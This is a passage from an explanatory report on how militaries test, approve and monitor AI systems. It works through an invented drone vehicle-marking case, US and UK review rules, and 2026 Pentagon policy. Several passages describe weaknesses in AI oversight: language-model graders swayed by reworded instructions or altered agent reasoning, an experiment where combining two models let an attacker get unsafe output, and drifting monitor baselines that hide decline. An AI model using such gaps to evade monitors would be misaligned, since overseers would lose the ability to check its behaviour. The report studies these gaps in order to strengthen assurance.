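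Warnings for conditions outside those tested are harder to design. The National Academies committee stresses the need to show operators when a system is at or near the limits of its abilities, particularly when the system cannot detect those limits itself. For the drone software, some warnings could come from outside the model. A clock can show that it is night, the drone measures its own altitude, and a simple measurement of contrast might detect dust or snow. None of these would detect a new paint scheme on the enemy's trucks. A screen without a warning therefore means only that none of the problems covered by these checks has occurred, and analysts should know which problems are covered.

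Bad procedures can lead even well-informed operators to rely on a system incorrectly. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not the operator. An army that expects its analysts to clear 30 marks a minute is in effect ordering them to confirm whatever they see, even if their training covered the effects of dust.

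Information also has to go from analysts back to testers, because analysts will meet conditions the testers never filmed. When an analyst rejects a mark, the software may have made an error, so the system could automatically send the testers the clip, with the weather, the software version and the analyst's reason. Analysts also need a way to report military vehicles that the software failed to mark, since those failures are not otherwise recorded. The testers should reply to reports, because people who repeatedly report a problem and hear nothing will probably stop reporting it.

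Even diligent analysts can report only the errors they notice, and they notice the fewest when the picture is poor. The testers should therefore also check a random sample of the confirmed marks against better evidence, such as footage from another sensor. For the analyst described earlier, who rejects three out of four wrong marks, a sample of 100 confirmed marks from dusty days would contain about 32 errors, none of which would be in the analyst's reports.

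## What commanders and officials need before they approve a system

Before any analyst uses the drone software, someone senior has to approve it. This person will probably never watch the dusty clips. They may have only an hour to decide, and their staff may already have formed a view. If something goes wrong later, they will have to explain why they approved it. They work from a summary, so the people who write it largely determine which risks the approver knows about.

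### Data, judgement and decision

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Testing produces data about how the system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation assesses those data against stated criteria. The fielding decision typically rests with an authority outside the test organisation, who considers that assessment alongside operational need, cost and schedule.

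In the invented example, testing showed that the software wrongly marked 8 of 100 civilian vehicles in blowing dust. Evaluation compared this with the army's limit of 2 per cent and found that the software fails. These results don't settle whether a brigade leaving for a dusty country next month should take the software, because that depends on things the testers don't know, such as what the brigade would use instead.

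Suppose the testers know how badly the brigade wants the software, and quietly relax the limit on its error rate in dust to 15 per cent. The true rate is very probably below 14 per cent, so they report that performance in dust is acceptable. The commander sees an acceptable system and an urgent need, and approves. Urgency has counted twice, first when the testers relaxed the limit and again when the commander decided. Nobody has accepted the risk in dust, because nobody above the testers knew about it. Testers who fear blame can make the opposite mistake and tighten the limit, which delays the software even though no commander chose to delay it.

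A commander who approves a system despite an unfavourable evaluation may announce that the software "has been thoroughly tested", which is true but isn't the reason for the approval. If the record lists the count, the verdict and the commander's reasons separately, a later inquiry can find out whether the testers miscounted, the criterion was wrong, or the commander took a risk that a sensible person might have taken.

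Richard and colleagues worry most about the argument that connects test results to behaviour in the field. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, such as that a system behaves repeatably and that evidence about it stays current. They conclude that agentic AI, which pursues goals over many steps using tools and memory, weakens all eight. Tests of such a system can satisfy every requirement of the process and still provide little evidence of what it will do in service. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. It promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", which is too general to help an approver much. Richard and colleagues think narrower claims could still be justified if the methods mature, for example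 about a mission with defined limits, or about how much the system's behaviour varies from run to run.

### Cutting a case down to a page

A summary of the drone case could accurately report only that version 2 wrongly marked 1.2 per cent of 1,000 civilian vehicles in a test, which is below the limit of 2 per cent. A commander who read only this would approve the software for use in dust. A summary should instead keep whatever would change the decision and omit the rest. The labelling instructions can stay in the evidence file if they are sound, but the summary must include the figure of 8 in 100.

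The space shuttle *Columbia* is the best-known case of an uncertainty that was lost as information passed up to decision-makers. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's left wing during launch. While the crew was in orbit, engineers at Boeing, a contractor, briefed NASA managers on the possible damage. One of their slides was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which sounds reassuring. But the last line, below several levels of bullet points, gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

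The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reproduced the slide with an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of data. The Board said it was easy to understand how a senior manager might read the slide and "not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation". It also observed that explanations and supporting details drop out as information passes from analysts to middle managers to leaders. In this case nobody had concealed anything, and the slide still included the crucial number, which was a reason to distrust the title. But the layout made that number look like a footnote.

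The Board also criticised the managers. Engineers who wanted better pictures of the wing had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA usually required proof that it was safe. A clearer slide might not have overcome that.

The page for the drone software might look like this. All the details are invented, and the estimates of remaining risk use the earlier assumptions that 5 per cent of the traffic is military and that analysts reject three out of four wrong marks.

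| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Approve version 2 for daylight surveillance of open desert in clear weather, with an analyst checking every mark. Do not approve it for use in blowing dust. |
| Claim and evidence | In clear weather, version 2 wrongly marks at most 2% of civilian vehicles. In the test it marked 4 of 900, and the true rate is very probably below 1%. |
| Reason for excluding dust | In dust it wrongly marked 8 of 100, and the true rate could be as high as 14%. |
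| Weakest step in the argument | The traffic in the brigade's area has to resemble the traffic in the test. Nobody has checked this. |
| Remaining risk | Per 1,000 vehicles in clear weather, about 4 wrong marks, of which analysts might confirm 1. In dust, about 76 and 19. |
| Not tested | Night, snow, deliberate deception, analysts working with the software, and how many military vehicles version 2 finds. |
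| Dissent | One of the four testers would wait for a trial with analysts. The other three think training and spot checks are enough for surveillance. |
| What would reverse the decision | More than 10 errors in a check of 100 confirmed marks, or signs that the enemy is disguising its vehicles. |

The row on remaining risk gives the error rate as a daily count so that a commander can picture it. If 1,000 vehicles a day pass in clear weather, analysts will wrongly confirm about one civilian vehicle a day as military. The commander knows better than any tester what happens to a vehicle once it is confirmed as military.

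The last entry under "not tested" is the most awkward, because the 92 per cent detection rate comes from version 1. A commander who sees the entry could order another test, or approve the software on condition that analysts keep watching the unmarked traffic themselves. Without the entry, the commander would probably assume that tests had shown the software could find military vehicles, since that is its purpose.

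The threshold in the last row comes from the same assumptions. In clear weather, about 3 of every 100 confirmed marks should be wrong, so more than 10 wrong marks in 100 would almost never happen by chance. Choosing the threshold before approval matters because agreeing on one will be much harder once the brigade depends on the software.

Teams tend to settle disagreements before a briefing, and the summary then reports only what they agreed on. If three of four testers are satisfied and the summary leaves out the fourth's doubt, those three have made part of the commander's decision. Suppliers can also dissent. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* records that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said the most advanced AI is "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is not publicly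 known to use any such model in autonomous weapons, but an official who had to approve one should know that its maker had advised against that use and was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

There is little official guidance on any of this. The University of York's *Provision of sufficient confidence in the required behaviour*, part of its guidance on assuring robots and autonomous systems, states that confidence must be sufficient for "a defensible decision" to allow operation, but its entry for practical guidance reads "To be determined". The supplier Synoptix writes in techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail* that assurance should give senior responsible owners evidence to defend their decisions. It also wants them to be able to trace a high-level claim down to the low-level evidence. The second demand is more useful, because an official can collect material for a defence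 after making up their mind. A test team could check a summary more directly by giving it to one official and the full case to another. If the two reach different decisions, the summary is missing something important.

### Colours and readiness levels

Many organisations reduce the page further, to a single colour. Suppose the army rates a system green if the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is within the 2 per cent limit, red if the measured rate is above the limit, and amber otherwise.

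| Condition | Wrong marks | Upper bound | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 12 of 1,000 | 1.9% | Green |
| Clear weather | 4 of 900 | 1.0% | Green |
| Dust | 8 of 100 | 14% | Red |
| Wet ground | 0 of 10 | 26% | Amber |
| Night | No test | None | None |

A briefing that shows only the first row is entirely green and hides the problems in the other rows. One more wrong mark in the test would have made that row amber. If the army had set the colours by the measured rate alone, wet ground would be green on the basis of only ten vehicles. Night was not tested, but whoever fills in a three-colour template has to choose a colour for it, and amber would suggest that somebody had tested it.

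Armed forces also use technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in operation). Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that the scale suits hardware better than AI. Software can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The drone software could reach that level after a few flights on clear days. The rating would be correct and useful for planning a budget, but it describes how far development has come, not how often the software is wrong.

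Browne and Bailey propose an AI Readiness Framework with five criteria, each of which a system must satisfy on the way to deployment:

- **Alignment:** the system's behaviour fits the commander's goals, the rules of engagement and ethical limits.
- **Justified confidence:** tests across varied conditions support relying on it.
- **Governance:** somebody is accountable, and there are arrangements for tracking versions and monitoring the system in use.
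- **Data readiness:** the training and test data represent the intended mission.
- **Human readiness:** users have the training and procedures to work with it.

An urgent need may justify fielding a system that only partly meets one criterion, if the shortfall is known and there is a plan to reduce the risk. In some cases, a low score on alignment or confidence should keep a system from being fielded until the developers fix it. If leaders want a high-performing model that nobody can explain, they must consciously waive the explainability requirement. This is the best part of the proposal because it requires someone to decide to accept a gap in the evidence.

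The framework still needs thresholds. Browne and Bailey concede that what counts as aligned enough is partly a value judgement, and that governance can become box-checking. Five ratings for a whole system can also mislead, as a single colour can. The drone software's data readiness is good for clear weather and poor for dust, so an average of the two would not be useful in either condition. Browne and Bailey allow caveats such as "do not use in X condition", but it would be safer to rate claims about stated conditions, as in the 2025 framework by Kapusta and colleagues, than to rate the system as a whole.

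### Formal review in Washington and London

The main American procedure is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. The department first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). Unless an autonomous weapon falls under a specific exemption, senior officials must review it before development and deployment, in addition to the usual tests and reviews.

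Under the 2023 text, three people have to approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. They must verify, among other things, that:

- commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force;
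- tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, have adequately assessed the weapon's performance and reliability;
- training and procedures for its users exist.

They also need a legal review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review.

The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group. According to Breaking Defense, these additions turned an amorphous process into "a clear procedure you can actually do". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers a green light. Both may be right, because people who know what evidence they need can produce it sooner.

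The procedure has two gaps. The first is that it doesn't cover much of the AI that influences the use of force. In the drone example, an analyst confirms every mark, so even if the army connected the software to a weapon, the result would probably count as semi-autonomous and be exempt. The software could then direct analysts' attention to civilian cars without any of the three officials learning about the dust. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would require new definitions.

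The other gap is that outsiders can't tell how well the review works. An earlier CSIS article, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, called it "incredibly rigorous". But DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. The three reviewers could closely question the weakest step in the argument, or they could sign off without questioning it.

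The British route is broader. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, the Ministry of Defence's main policy on adopting AI safely and responsibly, is not limited to weapons, so it would cover the vehicle-marking software. Part 1, a directive that the ministry published in November 2024, provides for Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee how their parts of defence apply the ministry's ethical principles. One of these principles is that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs.

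In this series, Part 1 normally sets out what people must do and Part 2 advises them how to do it. The ministry published only Part 1 of JSP 936 in 2024. Part 2 matters to an approver because "appropriately understand" is hard to test. An officer could claim to understand the drone software after reading only the one sentence about 1.2 per cent, and disproving that claim would take a format like the page above.

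### What the Pentagon changed in 2026

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In April the military revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official said in response that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

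The broadest change came on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The memorandum still requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it gave agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating them. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, a standard the drone software would not meet. However, the memorandum does not specify what an approver must see.

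The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treated the update as still to come. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon has apparently not published a new edition. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the existing review into law. Liang reports that the committee's draft defence bill would add testing criteria and require systems to record their target selection data and logic. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and it is uncertain whether the Senate's text will survive.

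A Pentagon instruction on software, in force since 8 September, requires a human to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The evidence package for the software must list the AI models, versions and significant datasets that developers used to generate or test it.

The other is a memo on counter-drone systems, which Hegseth signed on 28 September and later reissued with corrections. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approvers are to issue interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an approver doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify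 the secretary's office.

Requiring officials to justify a refusal is reasonable, since an unexplained refusal is as hard to question as an unexplained approval. But published accounts of the memo don't mention a requirement for a signed explanation of an approval. If no other rule requires one, an official who refuses because of doubts about the evidence must complete paperwork that an official who approves despite those doubts does not. The *Columbia* engineers were in a similar position because they had to prove that there was danger.

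The memo also requires approvers to use documentation from other services that have cleared the same configuration or use case. This should prevent much needless repetition, but the conditions of an approval have to be passed on with it. In the drone example, a second army unit might otherwise hear that the first had approved the software, but not that the approval covered only clear weather.

Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created on 30 September to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, may affect who tests them. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a single task force for operational testing, training and deployment. Its testers would know what units need, but they would also work for the organisation responsible for fielding the systems, so an approver would want to see their counts and criteria separately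 from their recommendation. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the project's leaders write that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that competitions, exercises and combat will decide which ones survive. Exercises can provide excellent evidence, but someone still has to record the conditions, including the weather.

### Speed and its price

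*Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) argues that Congress should require an operator trust assessment before an AI system enters production or operational use. Plummer, a former Army officer and defence official, calls the American acquisition process broken and describes radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. He expects secure but brittle systems if engineers define trustworthy AI, and systems that make it easy to blame someone if lawyers and compliance officers define it. Meanwhile, he expects adversaries who accept more risk to take the initiative.

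His questions for that assessment, such as whether the system works with poor communications and whether it fails gracefully, are good and can be answered by testing. Operators' trust alone is weaker evidence, since they may have formed it during a month of clear weather. An approver should see both the operators' opinion and the conditions in which they formed it.

Gallego (2026), a US senator, argues against haste in a letter to Hegseth about the 90-day deadline. He warns that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The United States could also lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an incident there. This would give an enemy a reason to provoke such an incident by deceiving a hastily fielded system. The letter predates any new text of the directive, so it describes possible harms rather than what the Pentagon has done.

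Both sides rely on a comparison of results with and without the system, which approvers often don't get to see. In the drone example, nobody measured what share of military vehicles an analyst finds without the software. Suppose an analyst using the software finds 90 per cent. On a road with 50 military vehicles a day, each day of delay means 15 more missed vehicles if analysts alone find 60 per cent, and one more if they find 88 per cent. A commander who is told that delay leads to deaths should ask what share analysts find alone. The army could measure this by giving a few analysts the existing clips with the marks removed.

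Delay also does less harm if the army splits the claim by weather. Since only a tenth of the test traffic passed in dust, a proper test in those conditions will take about ten times as much filming, unless the testers seek out dust storms. If the army waits for that test before approving anything, analysts go without the software in clear weather too. If it approves everything now, the commander becomes answerable for wrongly confirming about 19 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles that pass in dust. With the page in front of them, the commander can approve the software for clear weather now and pay for the filming in dust.

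## When a system changes after it was tested

Suppose the commander approves version 2 of the invented drone software for use in clear weather, where it wrongly marked 4 of 900 civilian vehicles in the test. A year later, anyone can still look up the 900 vehicles and check the arithmetic. But if the brigade is by then using different software or watching different traffic, the evidence may no longer support the claim.

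### How evidence goes out of date

The surroundings can change while the software stays the same. Suppose 50 of the 900 vehicles were lorries carrying pipes, and the software mistook the pipes for gun barrels on 2 of them. It also wrongly marked 2 of the other 850 vehicles. Then a company starts building a pipeline nearby, and pipe lorries become half the civilian traffic. If the software still wrongly marks 4 per cent of these and 0.2 per cent of the rest, its overall error rate rises from 0.4 to 2.1 per cent, above the army's limit of 2 per cent.

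An enemy changes the conditions on purpose and looks for the change that does the most damage. In the earlier example, 50 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, and the software marks 45 of them along with about 4 civilian ones. If the enemy discovers that tarpaulins fool the software and covers its vehicles, so that the software marks only 15 of the 50, the total falls from about 49 marks to about 19, which looks just like an enemy withdrawal on the analyst's screen.

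Developers also change the software itself. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an undated web page from the Pentagon's office for developmental testing (DTE&A), says that fixed configurations for testing are "a thing of the past" and that testing has to continue after fielding. It adds that formally approved policy is not yet available.

A platform can change a great deal through additions alone. Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for analysing battlefield data and identifying targets, has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). During this year's war with Iran, specialists at US Transportation Command built about 33 tools on Maven in two weeks, aiming to finish a first version of each within 24 hours. About half are still in use. These figures come from one official's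 interview with DefenseScoop, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). If they are right, a test of the platform in the first week would not have covered the tools its users had in the third.

Some changes are outside the army's control because another company owns the model. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report from March, notes that Maven used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk. If the Pentagon replaced Claude, it would need new evidence about every function that had relied on the model.

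A newer model may also be worse than an older one at particular tasks. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, published in War on the Rocks, cites METR results in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. The article argues that military units should control the models they use. That would prevent surprise replacements, but units would have to maintain the models themselves.

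Finally, a system that stores information as it runs can change without an update. The drone software keeps nothing from one clip to the next, but many AI agents keep a memory as they work through the steps of a task.

### What agents do to the argument

The review of testing practices that Richard and colleagues published in August 2026 is the most detailed study of this problem. It concerns agents in command and control, the work of directing military forces. The team took its 240 practices from 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. The researchers also interviewed a dozen people from test organisations, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. The eight assumptions they found fall into four groups:

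- **Specifiability:** testers can divide the system's possible behaviour into classes and sample from each. They know in advance what kinds of input it will receive, and which tools and databases it will use.
- **Stability:** repeated trials sample the same stable process. Test results stay valid until somebody declares a change, and the system's objective stays fixed.
- **Composability:** tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole.
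- **Supervisability:** a human operator understands the system well enough, and has enough authority and time, to prevent unacceptable behaviour.

The drone software satisfies most of these assumptions most of the time, but the agent in the study's first scenario can violate several at once. It maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of warships, using radar, aircraft, submarine sensors and allied reports, and decides which source to query next. If it does worse in a storm, the reason could be the weather or its choice of different sources, so its test results are hard to interpret.

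The agent also keeps its memory when one watch hands over to the next, so that the incoming officer gets an up-to-date picture. But it passes on its observations and inferences without distinguishing between them. Suppose it guesses on Monday that a faint contact is a fishing boat. By Wednesday, the officer on duty may see a fishing boat on the screen with no sign that this was a guess. The software version hasn't changed, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the system as it was during testing, but it would also remove the continuity the navy wanted.

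Suppose that in a hypothetical test in June, the agent started each of 50 trials with an empty memory and produced an accurate picture in 49. In September that result is still true, and the claim that the agent keeps an accurate picture is as clear as ever. But the agent's memory now holds three months of guesses, so the trials are no longer a good reason to believe the claim. Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken the argument in this sense, and not the evidence or the claim. A reader could check the evidence and the claim, find nothing wrong with either, and still be misled.

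The distinction is less clear in practice, because agents also make evidence harder to collect. Testers can use a language model to grade the record of what an agent did. Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewording the grading instructions without changing their meaning changed the verdicts. In other research, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. If a grader like that judged the 49 successes, they are open to doubt too.

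In the second scenario, a planning agent delegates supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents and merges their answers. Each answer may be sound on its own but assume a different timetable, so the error exists only in the merged plan. The staff officers who used to coordinate these plans might have noticed the conflict, but the planning agent now does that job. Combining models can also make them less secure. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), two models each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of a malicious user's requests when attacked separately, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time.

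Richard and colleagues then assess ten narrower claims that an assurance case for an agent might support:

| Claim | A possible source of evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy in one limited role and context | Scenarios sampled from declared operating conditions, as for self-driving cars | An enemy makes the conditions hard to declare |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | Review of every step | Labelling the steps is slow and expensive |
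| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules first | A program that blocks forbidden actions | Mission goals are too vague to turn into rules |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Many repeated runs, then monitoring | A good average can hide unstable results on some tasks |
| They can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it is justified | Logs, replays, and trials with altered memories | Developers rarely record where each memory came from |
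| Corrections reach everything that relied on the error, in time | Records of what depends on what | The error may do harm before every copy is corrected |
| Evidence about the parts also holds for the assembly | Tests of the whole, with different structures | Effects are often smaller than the variation between runs |
| Testers can observe and test what agents tell each other | Deliberately distorted messages | Standard formats for handing over tasks are still emerging |
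| They can trace failures to their origin and see how errors spread | Planted faults | Checks may miss a message that is well formed but wrong |
| They can detect behaviour that arises only from the combination | Monitoring of the whole assembly | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

A tester could find evidence against each of these claims, though none is as reassuring as "the system works". The first three come from the specifiability group, the next three from stability and the last four from composability.

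No claim covers supervisability. Richard and colleagues leave it out because assessing it would require experiments with human operators, and because nobody can judge whether an operator relies on an agent appropriately without first measuring how the agent behaves. This is a large omission, since armed forces usually promise human control when they introduce such systems.

The study is also limited to public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Its authors chose the interviewees through personal contacts. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of methods and agents and ran no tests of their own. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has tried them in command and control. The list of 240 practices is available only on request. The study therefore gives good reasons to question an argument about an agent, but it can't show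 that any particular system is unsafe.

### Agent Network's promises

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched on 25 June 2026, is the kind of system the study concerns. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the network's agents will give commanders options within seconds. The named contractors are Palantir, which developed Maven, and Lumbra, a newer firm.

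| Commitment | Detail in the announcement | What a reader would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Rigorous testing" | No methods, pass marks or results | What the testers tried, in which conditions, and how often it failed |
| "Operational evaluation" | No date or responsible test office | Results from real staffs, including the errors they overlooked |
| Oversight during development and fielding | No named overseer | Who can suspend the system, and on what grounds |
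| Commanders "in charge of every decision" | Agents do not select or strike targets autonomously | How long commanders have to decide, and how often they reject an option |

The launch announcement gives outsiders only claims, without supporting evidence. Test records would not normally appear in a launch announcement, and the Pentagon may have evidence that it has not published or that appears in less prominent documents.

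The last row would be hard to check even with data. Richard and colleagues point out that commanders' approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable, but also when approval becomes a habit. A rate of 99 per cent could have either cause, so they recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it.

The study's advice to make narrow claims also conflicts with the project's broad aims. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that the department wants to offer agents through a common network. The project list of CDAO, the office in charge, describes a scope "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". No single test could cover all of that, so each use would need its own evidence.

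Keeping the evidence current may be even harder. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence official outside the programme says many offices are building their own agents and calls tracking every agent's performance a major challenge. The official is describing agents across the department, but a common network would presumably face the same difficulty.

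### Expiry conditions and owners

Where testers cannot produce evidence, Richard and colleagues want somebody to manage the remaining uncertainty, with defined expiry conditions and assigned owners. The army could do this for all the evidence and assumptions behind the drone software:

| Item | Expires when | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in clear weather, 4 of 900 | Any learned component changes, in the software or the camera | Head of the test team |
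| Labels on the test footage | The army changes its definition of a military vehicle | Head of labelling |
| Assumption that local traffic resembles the test traffic | The brigade moves, or one vehicle type doubles its share of the traffic | Brigade intelligence officer |
| Assumption that analysts reject three in four wrong marks | The display changes, or half the trained analysts have left | Training officer |

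Every item could also expire after 12 months, in case a change went unnoticed. The length of this period is somewhat arbitrary. A short period leads to needless tests, and a long one leaves the army relying on old results.

Suppose the developer had built version 2 on another company's general-purpose image model, and that company then withdraws it. The developer switches to the successor model and delivers version 3. The error rate in the first row is immediately out of date, but the labels remain valid because they describe the vehicles, not the software. Testers can therefore run version 3 on the old footage for little more than the cost of computing time.

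Suppose version 3 wrongly marks 4 of the 900 civilian vehicles, the same number as version 2. The evidence file, which identifies each vehicle, shows that version 3 corrected the four old errors and introduced four new ones, all on ambulances. The footage contains only 12 ambulances, and version 2 got all of them right. Version 3 is therefore much more dangerous for people in ambulances, but comparing only the totals would not reveal this.

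The developer then retrains version 3 on footage of ambulances, so testers have to film new ambulances for the next test. Each repair uses up test material, which is probably the largest drawback of repeated testing. Rerunning the old footage also doesn't test the system under conditions missing from that footage, such as tarpaulins.

Not every change needs the full procedure. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from American medical regulation, which lets manufacturers get a limited range of changes authorised in advance. The army might let the developer adjust the marking threshold slightly if the software still passes the old test, but replacing the underlying model would fall outside any sensible range.

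Owners need time for the work and enough authority to suspend the software, though suspending it may make them unpopular in a brigade that depends on it. Naming an owner isn't enough to detect a change. The intelligence officer will learn about the pipeline only by looking at the traffic, and somebody else has to take over that duty when the officer changes posts. Expiry conditions work best for changes that people announce. If a supplier replaces a model without saying so, or an agent's memory gradually fills up, the army has to notice the effects.

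### Monitoring and retesting

The commander's approval for version 2 required retesting if a check of 100 confirmed marks found more than 10 errors. The army can keep this requirement for version 3. With the same traffic and equally careful analysts, a check should find about 3 errors at the tested error rate. If the true error rate were 3 per cent of civilian vehicles, the check would find about 15 errors on average and would trigger retesting about nine times in ten. At exactly 2 per cent, it would trigger retesting only about half the time.

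With traffic of 1,000 vehicles a day, 100 confirmed marks accumulate in under three days. Establishing what each vehicle really was takes more resources and may require another drone or a patrol.

This check is poor at detecting the tarpaulins. Wrong marks make up a larger share of the total because the software now marks so few military vehicles, but a check of 100 marks would still set off the trigger only about one time in ten. To detect the problem directly, the army has to look for military vehicles among those the software did not mark. Even when the software works as intended, only about 1 unmarked vehicle in 190 is military, so testers would have to examine about 1,900 unmarked vehicles to find ten military ones. A sudden fall in marks is a warning sign that is easier to spot, provided that the brigade can learn from another source whether the enemy has left.

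Monitoring also needs a fixed standard of comparison. Some systems keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour, and Richard and colleagues warn that this can hide a slow decline. Suppose the drone software's error rate grows by a tenth every month, and an alarm sounds if the rate is a quarter higher than the month before. Ignoring random variation, the alarm never sounds, even though the rate has passed 2 per cent after 16 months. An alarm that compared each month with the original test would have sounded in the third month.

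Another option in the study is to keep a frozen copy of the tested system and run it on a sample of live input. In the drone example, the army would run versions 2 and 3 on the same video and have people examine every vehicle on which they disagree. This needs extra computing power and the right to keep the old model, which the supplier of a rented model may refuse. It also can't reveal mistakes that both versions make. If tarpaulins fool both, the versions will agree, and the comparison won't flag those vehicles for examination.

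US Army Cyber Command already monitors its agents in a simpler way. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, as saying that people check the agents' work daily, retrain the agents if necessary and gradually let them do more alone. This is a sensible start, but it takes a lot of staff time, and each retraining produces an agent that earlier checks did not cover. The checks will also become less frequent as the agents gain autonomy, unless the command deliberately keeps some of the checks.

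### Assurance cases that use live data

An army could also use these results to update the assurance case so that it describes the system now in use. Engineers call this a dynamic assurance case. Similarly, *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) argues that some uncertainty about autonomous AI will always remain, so people need to keep revising the case and be open about how strong its claims are.

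In the drone example, the case would link the 2 per cent claim to the results of the spot checks. Suppose that in version 3's first month, checks find 12 errors among 300 confirmed marks, or 4 per cent. If analysts reject three in four wrong marks, the software is wrongly marking about 0.7 per cent of civilian vehicles. But if they have become more careful and reject nine in ten, the same 12 errors imply a rate of 1.8 per cent, close to the 2 per cent limit. The army can't tell from confirmed marks alone whether errors are few because the software is accurate or because the analysts are careful, so it would have to check some of the rejected marks too, which adds to the cost.

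The calculation can also go wrong without anyone noticing. If the share of military vehicles in the traffic changes, or the checks cover only easy examples, the assurance case will show a number that is up to date but wrong. Someone still has to review the argument periodically, including the assumptions that no incoming data cover.

Letting a program determine whether the claim still holds would also be risky, because a quiet week could produce a good number and put the software back into service after a serious problem. It would be safer to let bad data suspend the claim automatically but allow only its owner to restore it, after finding out what went wrong. A false alarm could then leave the brigade's analysts working without the software for several days.

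## Public and parliamentary scrutiny of military AI

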